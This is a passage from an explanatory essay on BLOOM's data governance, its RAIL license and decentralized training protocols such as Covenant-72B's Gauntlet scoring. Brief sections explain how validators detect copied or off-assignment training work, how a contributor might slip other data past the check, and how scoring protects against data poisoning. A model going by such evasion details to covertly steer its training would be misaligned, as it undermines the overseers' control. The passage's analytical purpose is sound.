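The team also removed duplicates from OSCAR, because models trained on repeated text perform worse and memorize more of it. One method, which compares short fingerprints of documents, marked only 0.7 percent of them as near-duplicates and made mistakes with long ones. For documents over 6,000 characters, the team instead searched for long shared passages and found that about 22 percent of the data was duplicated on average.

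Volunteers had more ambitious plans for privacy than the project could carry out. Twelve contributors worked on a tool to find names and other personal details in more than 100 languages, partly by translating text and checking whether a suspected name still looked like one. The project dropped the tool because ROOTS was very large, nobody could fully assess what the tool would do to the text, and the slot on Jean Zay was approaching. Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face led a simpler effort, which used fixed patterns to remove email addresses, social media handles, internet addresses and long numbers such as phone numbers. The team applied it only to OSCAR, which it considered the greatest privacy risk. The patterns would not have caught a person's name next to a description of an illness. This is a fairly clear case of Hugging Face staff finishing a job when volunteers ran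 out of time.

### Why adding a language did not give it equal weight

The rule for adding languages determined which languages were in the corpus, but each language's share depended on how much text the project could get, and these shares differ enormously.

| Language | Text in ROOTS | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 GB | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 GB | 16% |
| French | 208 GB | 13% |
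| Basque | 2.4 GB | 0.15% |
| Swahili | 0.24 GB | 0.015% |
| All 21 Niger-Congo languages | 0.43 GB | 0.027% |

Counting languages makes ROOTS look much more balanced than it is. Niger-Congo languages are 21 of its 46, but the corpus has more than 1,100 times as much text in English as in all 21 combined. Swahili and Yoruba account for three-quarters of the Niger-Congo text, while Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a novella.

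Part of the gap reflects how much digital text exists in each language, which no working group could change in a year. OSCAR, the largest single addition to the corpus, probably widened the gap. The team added OSCAR text only in the 13 languages for which native speakers had supplied filter settings, and none of them was a Niger-Congo language. This caution was reasonable, because unfiltered web text in a small language can be mostly rubbish.

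Basque benefited from having organized speakers. ROOTS contains ten times as much Basque text as Swahili text, although Swahili has many times more speakers. Basque researchers had already built a large web corpus, BigScience held a hackathon for the language, and a native speaker helped set its OSCAR filters. So the right to add a language most helped communities that already had researchers and digital archives. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem within languages, since relying on medium-sized and large digital sources still favors privileged voices and varieties.

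BigScience could not realistically have given all 46 languages equal weight in the training data. Cutting every larger language down to the size of Swahili would have left about 6 gigabytes of text in total, less than 1 percent of what it used. Capping the largest languages or repeating text in the small ones during training would be compromises, but the three-speaker rule gave no one a right to demand either.

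The imbalance carried over into post-training. At another series of hackathons, BigScience collaborators wrote more than 2,000 prompts that turn existing English datasets into written requests with answers. The project later extended the collection to 46 languages and used it to train BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions better. The extended collection closely followed the language proportions of ROOTS, so speakers of small languages gained little extra influence from it.

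### The proposed Data Stewardship Organization

BigScience's data governance group, which grew from about 10 people to more than 50, considered what rights people should have over their data. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) recount in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* that participants with ties to Africa and Southeast Asia warned that completely open data could invite exploitation, because others could profit from a community's language without giving anything back. The group included a right to share in the benefits among its values, alongside privacy, consent and the right to contest how others use one's data.

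The usual ways of sharing datasets serve those values badly. When a researcher posts a dataset for anyone to download, copies can circulate for years after the original has changed, and people who appear in the data have no obvious person to complain to. The group proposed an international network with six kinds of actor, in which the Data Stewardship Organization would connect the others.

| Actor | Role | Possible example |
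|---|---|---|
| Data rights-holders | Decide whether and how others may use their data | A journalist or a social media user |
| Data providers | Bring data into the network | A newspaper or an archive |
| Data hosts | Store the data and control access to it | A university or nonprofit in the same region |
| Data modelers | Request data and train models on it | A research team |
| Data Stewardship Organization | Gives everyone a place to negotiate, and supplies standard contracts and tools | A body with representatives of the other five |
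| Data helpers | Advise on law and speak for affected people | Lawyers and advocacy groups |

An organization could have more than one role. A newspaper that owns its articles would be both a rights-holder and a provider. Jernite and colleagues wanted hosts in many parts of the world, so that a person with a complaint would deal with someone who knew the local language and law.

The network would depend on contracts between providers, hosts and modelers. The Data Stewardship Organization would offer a template to providers who couldn't afford a lawyer, but would not sign the contracts itself. Other providers could use their own terms, such as a license based on Māori principles of data sovereignty. The organization would also sort licenses into types so that a host could combine data from several providers without working out every conflict from scratch.

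Restrictions would pass from one holder to the next, an arrangement the proposal calls contractual flow-down. For example, if a radio archive provides transcripts for research only, the host must include that limit in its contract with any research team, and may add limits of its own. The team must follow both sets of limits and may not pass the transcripts on, because someone who had signed no contract could ignore the limits.

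BigScience drafted a provider-host agreement, which Jernite and colleagues published as version 0.1. Providers can choose terms ranging from keeping the data private to releasing it under an open license. They can also require anyone who makes a model from the data to release that model under a RAIL license. Either side can end the agreement with 60 days' notice and a written reason, after which both must stop using the data within 14 days and delete it. One clause grants the host an "irrevocable, perpetual" license, which fits poorly with the right to terminate, and a provider would want a lawyer to resolve that before signing.

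### What a removal request could and could not do

In a hypothetical case, a woman in Lyon described an illness on a French web forum under her own name. A provider brought the forum's posts into the network, a French host stored them, and a research team trained a model on them. The woman now wants her post removed.

Under the proposal, she would first have to learn that the post was in the collection. She would then write to the host, which would check her request against French and European law and the network's own guidelines. If the host approved the request, it would delete the post from its copy. The research team might still have the old version, but its contract could require the team to download a new one after a fixed period. The new version would not contain the post, so neither would the training data of any model trained on it. The ban on sharing should mean that few other copies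 of the old version existed.

Removing her post's influence from the existing model is harder. Training adjusted the model's weights slightly in response to her post and to hundreds of millions of other documents, and the weights contain no separate entry for her that anyone could delete. The reliable way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the post, which for BLOOM would take several more months on a supercomputer. Anyone who had already downloaded the old weights could keep using them.

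The model probably could not recite her post, because text that appears once is usually harder to extract than text that appears often. Piktus and colleagues found that BLOOM correctly continued Hamlet's "To be or not to be", which has at least 47 sources in ROOTS, but not a less famous line from *Macbeth* with at least seven. But someone worried about her medical history may want more certainty, and she has no practical way to check every question that might bring it out.

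The draft agreement treats existing models similarly. When a provider and host end their contract, the duty to delete covers the data and processed versions of it, but not completed "derived work", a term broad enough to include a trained model. The clause covers contracts between organizations, and an individual's legal rights might go further. Still, it suggests that the drafters did not expect providers to be able to recall a model, with good reason, since few people would build one if any of several hundred providers could later force them to destroy it. The woman in Lyon's consent therefore matters most before training, but hardly anyone would have asked for it then.

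### What BigScience put into practice

BigScience used parts of this plan for ROOTS. Le Scao and colleagues say that there was too little time before training began to fully establish an international organization. Instead, when they could, participants sought explicit permission from specific providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large collection of scientific papers. They also kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing, so that they could trace each one and handle it according to its own terms.

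This worked for sources with an identifiable owner. For OSCAR, Laurençon and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to identify the individual authors and ask for their consent, so the people with the least say over BLOOM also benefited least from its governance work.

BigScience also released the corpus in parts, but could distribute only 223 of its 498 components (45 percent) because of licenses, privacy risks or agreements with custodians. Researchers with a relevant project could apply for access to the full corpus. These restrictions made BLOOM harder for outsiders to study, but they were needed to respect the providers' terms, so the low figure is partly a sign that the governance work had an effect.

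In February 2023, Piktus and colleagues released a search engine for all of ROOTS. It showed extracts of up to 128 words and hid personal details it recognized, although the stored OSCAR text remained unredacted. Anyone could search for their own name and flag a passage that infringed their privacy or copyright. People could therefore find out whether their writing was in the corpus, which they had to know before requesting its removal.

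By then, however, the body that should have handled the request no longer existed. According to Piktus and colleagues, the governance structure operated only during the workshop, and they collected the flags mainly for research. They suggested that any later project with the same hosts and agreements could use the flags to honor removal requests. As of 2026, it is unclear whether any project has done so. The woman in Lyon could have found her post and reported it, but she would probably have had to rely on European data protection law to make anyone delete it.

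## What did the ethical charter and the RAIL license bind anyone to do?

BigScience's data governance arrangements mostly ended with the workshop, but its participants also wrote two sets of rules meant to last longer, an ethical charter for themselves and a license for anyone who used BLOOM. The charter committed members to five values but set no penalty for ignoring them. The license created legal duties, but nobody had the job of enforcing them.

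### How participants wrote the charter

Participants started by collecting their shared values in a common document. For several months, they met live every two weeks and, between meetings, wrote to each other on Slack and in comments on the draft. Akiki and colleagues found this mix particularly important because discussions of how to define the values stirred strong feelings. Participation increased once there was a first draft to react to. Specialists in applied ethics and law made a final revision, and participants adopted the latest version through a questionnaire.

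Akiki and colleagues do not report how many people answered the questionnaire or whether anyone voted against the charter. (The 24 replies mentioned earlier were to the closing survey.) Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the charter expressed the values of the whole community or only of the people who had time for a meeting every two weeks.

The charter divides its values into intrinsic ones, which are worth having for their own sake, and extrinsic ones, which are means to the intrinsic ones. Members could replace an extrinsic value if they found a better means.

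| Intrinsic value | What members committed to | Means of achieving it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | A welcoming project, with equal access to its results | Work across disciplines |
| Diversity | Members from many countries, fields and kinds of institution | A multilingual model |
| Reproducibility | Experiments that others can repeat | Transparency |
| Openness | A project researchers anywhere can join, and open release that takes risks into account | Accessibility to the wider public |
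| Responsibility | Individual and collective responsibility for social and environmental effects | None listed |

Participants adopted value pluralism, the view that several values can matter without any one being supreme, and did not rank the five values. Jernite and colleagues considered utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics ill-suited to the project because these traditions work toward a unified definition of values. They preferred the Confucian idea of harmony, in which people with different views confront one another and look for a balance without having to become alike.

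This is somewhat unfair to Western philosophy, which has many pluralists, and the charter itself takes the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic values from an Oxford handbook. Harmony also gives little guidance when two values conflict. For example, reproducibility was a reason to publish all of ROOTS, while responsibility toward the people in the data was a reason to withhold some of it. BigScience withheld more than half of the components for the legal and privacy reasons already described, not because the charter put one value above the other.

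### Was the right to object a veto?

Under the charter, a member who disagreed with one of the values had "the right to object at appropriate times and places". The text does not specify who decides which times and places are appropriate, or what must happen after an objection.

BigScience's consensus rule fills part of this gap. Participants were supposed to deal with objections before moving on, but according to Jernite and colleagues, in a few cases they gave up and asked another core organizer to decide. A member who held out could therefore expect someone else to settle the matter, so the right to object fell short of a veto. It was at most a share in the decision, the third step on the scale of influence.

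The charter also made members accountable, individually and as a group, for keeping to it, but it named no one to hear complaints and set no sanctions. In *Stronger Together* (2023), Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues contrast this kind of document with a company's code of ethics, where a violation can lead to internal sanctions. They class ethical charters as soft law and conclude that a charter alone is hard to enforce.

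BigScience missed at least one of the charter's targets, the "immediate goal" of covering the world's 20 most spoken languages. Russian, German and Japanese are normally on that list, but the ROOTS corpus lacks them. The project trained BLOOM on it anyway, which was probably sensible given its fixed slot on Jean Zay. Missing a target is less serious than betraying a value, but it suggests members treated the charter as guidance.

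### From the charter to the license

The charter had a clearer effect on how BigScience released BLOOM. Its commitment to openness was a reason to give everyone the model, but its commitment to responsibility was a reason to keep some control over how people used it. The organizers first considered a non-commercial license but, according to Jernite and colleagues, dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define and was often less relevant to harm than other features of a use. Such a license would have stopped a small company from selling a grammar checker but not an unpaid volunteer from running a harassment campaign. BigScience instead allowed every kind of user and prohibited particular uses.

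Pistilli and colleagues connect the charter's value of openness to the license's generous terms for sharing the model, and its value of responsibility to the license's list of prohibited uses. They were Hugging Face staff and several had worked on BigScience, so they may make the process sound tidier than it was. But they did not invent the connection afterwards, because the license's preamble already cites the charter.

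The idea of putting a list of prohibited uses in a license came from outside the charter. Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues described it as behavioral-use licensing in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022). The RAIL Initiative, which promotes such licenses, reports in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* that it co-developed BLOOM's license as part of BigScience. Contractor belonged to BigScience's model governance group and co-authored Jernite and colleagues' account of the release.

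The drafters took the prohibited uses from BLOOM's model card (a document describing the model's intended uses and limitations), participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the European Union's proposed AI Act. The clause on exploiting vulnerable people follows the European Commission's 2021 proposal almost word for word. Participants were partly choosing among rules that legislators had already written. Jernite and colleagues describe discussions about the license but no vote on it.

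### What the license allows and prohibits

BigScience (2022) dated the license May 19, while BLOOM was still in training. The license is free and applies worldwide. It allows anyone to copy, modify and distribute the model or run it as a paid service. It also grants patent rights, but users lose these if they sue someone for patent infringement over the model. BigScience claims no rights in the text that users generate. The use restrictions do not apply to the accompanying code, and the license does not cover the training corpus.

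The full text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, an entry in a catalog of software licenses, has 13 prohibited uses.

| Area | Prohibited uses |
|---|---|
| Law and minors | Breaking any applicable law; exploiting or harming minors |
| Deception | Spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others; impersonating people; generating or spreading content without disclosing that a machine wrote it |
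| Harm to individuals | Defaming or harassing people; spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone; exploiting a group's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause harm |
| Unfair treatment | Discriminating on legally protected grounds; discriminating against or harming people because of their social behavior or personality; fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights |
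| Sensitive fields | Giving medical advice or interpreting medical results; producing information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum |

These clauses differ in what someone would have to prove. Spreading false information violates the license only if the user meant to harm others, which is difficult to show. A use that has a discriminatory effect violates it whatever the user intended. A use can violate the medical clause without bad intentions or a bad result.

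Suppose a library fine-tunes BLOOM to summarize local news and charges subscribers for the service. BigScience's *bloom 560m*, the model card for a small version of BLOOM, lists summarization among the intended uses, and the license permits fine-tuning and charging a fee. The library must label the summaries as machine-written and require subscribers who use the model to follow the license's use restrictions. If it gives its fine-tuned model to another library, it must pass on the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed.

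The license prohibits a clinic from using the library's version to explain blood test results to patients, even if the explanations are accurate and the patients have agreed. That is reasonable caution for a research model, but it could leave patients without an explanation when no available doctor speaks their language.

The library and the clinic would be running the same weights. If a library subscriber pasted in blood test results, the model would probably interpret them. The license's drafters had real influence over how others may use the model, but nothing in the license affects which words it generates. BigScience could have tried to change the model's tendency to interpret such results through fine-tuning.

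### Who has to follow the restrictions, and who could enforce them?

The restrictions apply to BLOOM and its derivatives. Derivatives include models made by modifying BLOOM's weights and separate models trained to behave like it, for example on text it generated. If a startup fine-tunes BLOOM and another company trains a smaller model to imitate the startup's version, both companies must include the restrictions as enforceable terms in their agreements with users.

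Under the RAIL license, anyone who distributes a modified version of BigScience's model must pass on its prohibitions. They can otherwise set their own terms, and they don't have to publish their weights. The GPL family of open-source licenses, by contrast, requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share it on the same terms.

The license is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience". BigScience was never a legal entity, so there is no organization with lawyers, a budget or a complaints office to enforce it. An individual contributor could perhaps sue, but would need to own rights in the model. Pistilli and colleagues note that enforcing most licenses depends on a valid copyright claim, and that the consequences of a breach vary considerably between countries. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since an automatic process produces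 them. Courts in Germany and the United States have treated breaches of open-source licenses as copyright infringement, which lends the general approach some support, but those cases concerned ordinary software.

BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely. That right would be useful for a model on its own servers, but BigScience has no obvious way to restrict a copy on someone else's machine. The license's copyright permission is "irrevocable", though subject to the terms, and no clause ends it when a user breaks them. BigCode, BigScience's successor project for code models, later made compliance an explicit condition of the permission, which should make it easier to argue that violators don't have permission.

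The people most likely to be hurt by misuse are in an even weaker position. Someone defamed in text generated by BLOOM is not a party to the license and would probably have to rely on ordinary defamation law.

### The dispute with open-source advocates

Free and open-source software has long rested on four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to redistribute it and to distribute modified versions. BLOOM's license includes a list of prohibited uses, which is incompatible with the first freedom. ScanCode LicenseDB classifies the license as "Proprietary Free", which roughly means that the model costs nothing but comes with restrictions.

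The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, included BLOOM in its work on a definition of open-source AI. According to the OSI's *Report from BLOOM working group*, nine volunteers, including Contractor, scored how much people need each of BLOOM's components to use, study, modify or share the model. Training data, for example, scored 5 for studying the model but 1 for sharing it.

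The group gave no verdict on the license. One commenter asked why the group existed, since a model under a proprietary license would remain proprietary whatever people decided about its data. The reply was that every system under review described itself as open. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues note that the OSI's finished definition reaffirms the four freedoms. BLOOM's license therefore could not meet the definition, no matter how much of the code and data BigScience published.

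The licensors mostly don't claim that the license is open source. In August 2022, BigScience adapted it into Open RAIL-M, a general version for other models, and wrote that permissive open-source licenses had inspired its grant of rights. McDuff and Contractor helped create this kind of license, and in their 2025 paper they use the name RAIL to distinguish it from open source. They present use restrictions as an option for developers. Pistilli and colleagues add that a license can work as a community norm. They think the GPL has done so, because most people respect it without being taken to court.

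The two sides largely agree about what the license does but disagree about whether developers should decide which uses are acceptable. The best argument for BigScience is that in 2022 the AI Act was still a proposal, while a license could apply from the day of release. But the volunteers wrote rules for people around the world who had not chosen them.

BigScience invited comments on the license in a public thread, yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A researcher who hides secret messages in natural-looking text objected to the license's requirement to disclose machine-written content. His methods might one day help people evade censorship, and they work only if the censor does not realize that a machine wrote the text. A BigScience representative offered to discuss the point with other members, but no decision appears in the thread.

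BLOOM's license prohibits any use that breaks applicable law, which makes things worse for a user trying to evade censorship in a country where doing so is illegal. He would violate the license as well as the law. Under an open-source license, the state could still punish him, but the developers would not have prohibited his use themselves.

### Adoption and compliance

Many developers have adopted use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Behavioral-use licenses covered 12.1 percent and open-source licenses 61.5 percent. These percentages only make sense as shares of the licensed models, which would mean that roughly 79,000 models had use restrictions.

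The researchers counted any license with behavioral restrictions, including those Meta and Google wrote for their Llama and Gemma models, so the count does not measure BigScience's own influence. The trend is also less clear than the paper suggests. The paper describes continuing growth, but it cites an earlier study by some of the same researchers that found a share of over 20 percent around the end of 2023. The two studies may have counted differently, or open-source models may have grown faster than restricted ones. Some developers have moved away from restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used them for its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT License, which has none.

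Compliance seems to be poor, at least in the licenses that projects declare. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into more than 136,000 software projects on GitHub. Only 0.4 percent of the projects using models with specialized machine-learning licenses, a category that includes use-restricted ones, kept those terms. Most had a permissive license instead. Across all license types, 35.5 percent of the links between models and projects had a license conflict.

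These figures compare license labels and don't measure what people did with the models. A project may use a model harmlessly without including the required terms, or include them all and still harass people. The conflict rate also depends heavily on the rules used to calculate it. Only 3.2 percent of the same links conflict under a European Union compatibility table, which does not cover the newer AI licenses.

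Developers also neglect licenses that have no ethical conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) audited models labeled with common permissive licenses, which require little more than keeping the license text and copyright notice, and found that 95.8 percent lacked the full license text. Of the applications using models that had the right documents, only 5.75 percent preserved the models' notices. Many developers apparently don't read the terms, so dropping BLOOM's restrictions is weak evidence that a developer disagrees with them.

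Some companies take the terms seriously. The *BigScience RAIL Guide* from SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company, tells developers to apply the same restrictions to derived models and to consult the company's open-source office before building a service. The license may have its greatest effect on cautious organizations like this one, which were perhaps already the least likely to misuse BLOOM.

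None of these studies documents anyone enforcing a behavioral-use clause. McDuff and colleagues write that such clauses have not been tested in court, and that tools for checking whether users obey them are "severely lacking". Software that scans code can detect that a project loads BLOOM, but not whether it uses the model to summarize the news or to interpret blood tests. A violation would probably be discovered only if someone noticed the harm and could trace the text back to the model. Even then, it is unclear which of BigScience's former participants would act.

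## What does a hardware contributor do, and what can they decide during a run?

Contributors to decentralized runs are supervised much more closely than BigScience could supervise BLOOM's users. In Covenant-72B, software assigned each peer its work, scored the result and either used or discarded it, all within about 20 minutes.

### One round of Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues describe a round as 20 minutes of training followed by about 70 seconds of exchanging results. Each peer went through the same steps.

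1. It started from the shared weights. Every peer had an identical copy of all 72 billion.
2. It read its assigned shards, the pieces into which Covenant AI had divided the corpus. Two peers' assignments could overlap.
3. It trained alone for 30 steps. In each step, the peer ran 192 passages of 2,048 tokens through its own copy of the model and adjusted the weights. This came to about 11.8 million tokens per round.
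4. It calculated its pseudo-gradient, the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it ended with.
5. It compressed the pseudo-gradient and uploaded it to online storage, where the other peers could download it.
6. A validator program scored the submissions and accepted up to 20 of them.
7. Every peer downloaded the accepted submissions, averaged them and updated its copy, so all the copies matched again.

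The training method is called SparseLoCo. For peer r in round t, the pseudo-gradient is:

Δᵣ = θ(t) − θᵣ(t, 30)

Here θ(t) is the list of shared weights at the start of the round, and θᵣ(t, 30) is the same list in peer r's copy after 30 steps. If the peer's training moves one weight from 0.500 to 0.497, the pseudo-gradient for that weight is 0.003. A positive pseudo-gradient means the weight should go down, so the update below has a minus sign.

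Sending 72 billion such numbers over an ordinary connection would take far too long. SparseLoCo divides most of the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, rounded to 2 bits each. The position of each change takes another 12 bits. A block therefore needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 1/146 of the 131,072 bits needed to send all 4,096 changes at the usual 32 bits each.

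The peer doesn't throw away what it leaves out:

Δ̂ᵣ = Q(Top-64(0.95 eᵣ + Δᵣ))

The peer shrinks eᵣ, the remainder from earlier rounds, by 5 percent and adds it to the new change. Top-64 picks the largest values in each block, Q rounds them, and the peer uploads the result, the compressed pseudo-gradient Δ̂ᵣ. A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction will eventually be large enough to send.

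The shared model then changes as follows:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α × (1/R) × Σ Δ̂ᵣ

R is the number of peers whose submissions the validator accepted. Σ sums their compressed pseudo-gradients, and dividing by R gives the average. The outer learning rate, α, sets how far the shared weights move in the direction of that average, and θ(t+1) is the list of weights everyone starts the next round with.

Covenant AI chose all the settings in these formulas and changed some of them during the run. It kept α at 1 for most of the training and lowered it to 0.65 when progress began to level off. Fewer peers took part than the company needed to reach its target amount of text on time, so the run lasted longer, and the company extended each peer's internal learning rate schedule.

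### How Gauntlet scores a peer

Covenant AI did not know most of its contributors and rewarded them for their work, so it had to expect some to cheat. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, comes from *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025).

The main measure is the LossScore. Loss is a number for how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The validator measures the loss on a small batch of text, applies one peer's pseudo-gradient to the model and measures the loss again:

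LossScore = loss before − loss after

A positive score means the peer's work helped. The validator applies the change at a reduced size, because one peer's pseudo-gradient is noisier than the average of many. Peers that process more text tend to score better, so an owner with faster machines has an advantage.

Testing every peer in every round would take a lot of compute, so the validator tests a random selection, ranks them, and updates each one's long-term rating using a method designed for multiplayer games. It also runs quick checks on every peer, such as whether the peer is still synchronized with the shared model.

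A good LossScore does not prove that a peer did any training. Since peers can download one another's submissions, a lazy one could copy somebody else's and score well. Gauntlet therefore gives peers different text and keeps a second record:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

Here, μ is the peer's running record, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much past results count. The sign function returns +1 if the pseudo-gradient helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so an honest peer should collect mostly +1s. A copied submission fits someone else's assignment, so its +1s and −1s should roughly cancel out.

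According to *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), Gauntlet also uses separate assignments to counter repeat registration. If an owner registers one machine as five peers, that machine must finish five assignments in the same 20 minutes.

### What happens to a peer that prefers other texts?

Suppose 17 peers contribute to a round, about the average for Covenant-72B. Sixteen train on the web text they were given. The owner of the seventeenth thinks the model will know too little about West Africa and tries to help by training on accurate English-language Nigerian newspapers instead.

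If the validator accepts the submission, it counts for one seventeenth of the average, or 5.9 percent. Take a single weight, and suppose the sixteen other peers each send 0.002 while the seventeenth sends −0.002. With α at 1, the weight goes down by:

(16 × 0.002 − 0.002) / 17 ≈ 0.00176

It would have gone down by 0.002 if all 17 peers had agreed, so one dissenting peer reduces the change by about 12 percent. The owner cannot increase this effect much by sending larger numbers, because Gauntlet scales submissions relative to their median size. A single round would probably have no visible effect on the finished model, but several thousand rounds might.

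Gauntlet makes it hard to get that far. These scores are invented, but they show the pattern:

| | Peer that used its assigned text | Peer that used newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| LossScore on assigned text | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| LossScore on random text | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Difference | +0.010 | −0.001 |
| Added to the record as | +1 | −1 |

The newspapers improved the model's English a little, so both of the second peer's LossScores are positive. But they gave it no advantage on its assigned text, and in other rounds the difference could just as easily be slightly positive. If the peer starts with a good record of 0.9 and γ is also 0.9, one −1 lowers the record to 0.71. After ten checks with about as many −1s as +1s, it would be around 0.3, while an honest peer's record would be close to 1. The newspaper peer would also rank lower on LossScore itself, since the others' training helps more with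 web text. The validator combines these signals when it picks contributors, and other peers are usually waiting for a place.

The protocol treats the owner's preference as a fault because it cannot distinguish the two. The validator receives only two LossScores, and a copied submission or a bug that loaded the wrong file could produce the same pair. Comparing the scores also gives some protection against data poisoning, the deliberate use of training text meant to corrupt a model.

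There is a good reason to assign peers the text they train on. When a coordinator knows nothing about a contributor, the model's improvement on assigned text is some of the best available evidence of honest work. If every peer could choose its own text, the validator would have trouble distinguishing peers who chose on principle from those who were avoiding the work.

However, this doesn't explain why Covenant AI alone should pick the text. Gauntlet enforces any assignment, so it would work just as well if the peers had voted to include Nigerian newspapers in the corpus. Keeping the choice of corpus inside the company was a governance decision that the scoring system did not require.

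The owner could try to evade the check by training on the assigned text for 28 steps and on newspapers for the last two. The pseudo-gradient would probably still fit the assigned text better than random text. But this influence works only if nobody notices it. A BigScience participant who wanted more Nigerian text could ask for it openly and might persuade others to help find it.

Nous Research, which built a network called Psyche for training models over the internet, faces the same problem with a different kind of check. *Democratizing AI*, from Nous Research, describes a plan to have some machines repeat others' work and compare the results. Even when nobody cheats, two machines rarely produce identical results, because tiny rounding differences build up over billions of calculations, so somebody has to decide how much difference to allow. A limit that is too strict will reject honest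 work, while one that is too loose could give attackers a "subtle and consistent influence" on training. Attackers here would include a well-meaning owner who used unusual training data. Nous Research says practical verification is still an open problem.

### How many peers took part?

At least 70 peers contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round and the validator used the work of 16.9.

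In a typical round, about 31 percent of the active peers trained for 20 minutes without affecting the model. Some had failed a check. Others may have been left out only because Covenant AI capped each round at 20 contributors and deliberately kept a few more peers active than it needed, to replace any that dropped out.

The figure of 70 is a count of identities registered on a blockchain. Lidin and colleagues call it a lower bound because an identity can pass from one participant to another. It could also be too high as a count of independent owners, since a company with enough processors could honestly run several peers. Either way, the group was probably much smaller than the 365 people with recorded contributions to BigScience.

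### What does "permissionless" mean in practice?

The most detailed record of who gets into a permissionless run comes from Pluralis Research, which trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, between May 14 and June 23, 2026. Outside contributors supplied 330 machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system used for the run.

Whereas Covenant-72B gives every peer a full copy of the model, Agora cuts the model into seven consecutive stages and gives each machine one. A separate program called a trainer sends a passage of text to a machine holding the first stage, which returns a set of numbers. The trainer forwards these to a machine with the second stage, and so on until the last stage calculates the loss. Corrections then travel back along the same route. Machines that hold the same stage regularly average a small part of their weights so that their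 copies don't drift apart.

Pluralis allowed contributors to hold only the five middle stages and ran the first and last itself. A contributor's machine therefore received and returned numbers without seeing the text, so an owner who preferred Nigerian newspapers could not have substituted them. Only Pluralis's own machines, which had faster and more reliable connections, calculated the averages within each stage.

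An ordinary contributor with one machine never had the complete weights. But Pluralis had several machines on every stage and saved regular checkpoints, so it could presumably have put the whole model together at any time, even though Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the complete weights. They acknowledge that this run "was not decentralized" and present operation without a central organizer as a goal.

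Anyone could ask to join without explaining who they were or why they were interested. A program called the Authorizer made the decision, and its requirements were quite specific:

- a graphics card from an approved list, mostly consumer models, with at least 24 gigabytes of memory
- 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory
- a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds
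- an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software

Pluralis also capped the run at 60 contributors at a time, which turned out to be the biggest obstacle to joining. Of the 612 distinct clients that tried to join, counted by internet address, 208 (34 percent) got in at least once, and half of those waited more than about six hours. The 34 percent figure is a fairer measure of how open the run was than the Authorizer's rejection of 99.98 percent of more than 3.3 million requests, because most of those requests came from software that kept retrying while the run was full.

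Pluralis could tighten the requirements during the run. It also gave each machine a short-lived credential and could remove a contributor by declining to renew it. The run was permissionless in that no employee had to approve each applicant, but the company still controlled who could join.

The hardware rules also determined which members of the public could take part. Someone with a powerful gaming computer might have qualified for Agora but could not have joined Covenant-72B, which called for data-center processors. Pluralis would have turned away a Covenant-72B peer who offered those processors to Agora, because it wanted to show that training works on small, scattered machines.

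INTELLECT-1, the whitelisted run from 2024, looks less closed in the account of its coordinator, Prime Intellect. The company's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute computing power through the company's platform and promised easier ways to use one's own hardware later. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) lists 30 providers, including companies and individuals. At most 14 nodes, each with eight H100 processors, ran at once. The nodes communicated over a private network, and the team added new ones only every few days, so Prime Intellect presumably had to admit each one.

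Whitelisting might leave more room for contributors to participate in decisions. Permissionless runs can admit strangers partly because they give them no say in the run. A coordinator that knows its 30 contributors could ask them what they think of the corpus, and would have less reason to suspect that an unusual suggestion was an attack.

### Contributing answers instead of weight changes

In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), outsiders helped with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model tries out answers and learns from the ones that score well. The project divided the work between three kinds of machine. Inference workers used the current model to write reasoning and answers, validators checked these samples, and training workers used the approved samples to update the model. The new weights then went back to the inference workers.

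The training workers used a method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers to a math problem and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning like that in the correct answer and less likely to produce reasoning like that in the wrong ones.

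Peers in Covenant-72B sent back proposed changes to the weights, whereas inference workers in INTELLECT-2 sent back only text. Running a model takes less memory than training it, so consumer graphics cards were enough for these workers. Their work was also easier to check. Validators used TOPLOC, which confirms from compact fingerprints that a sample came from the expected model. This takes much less time than generating the sample.

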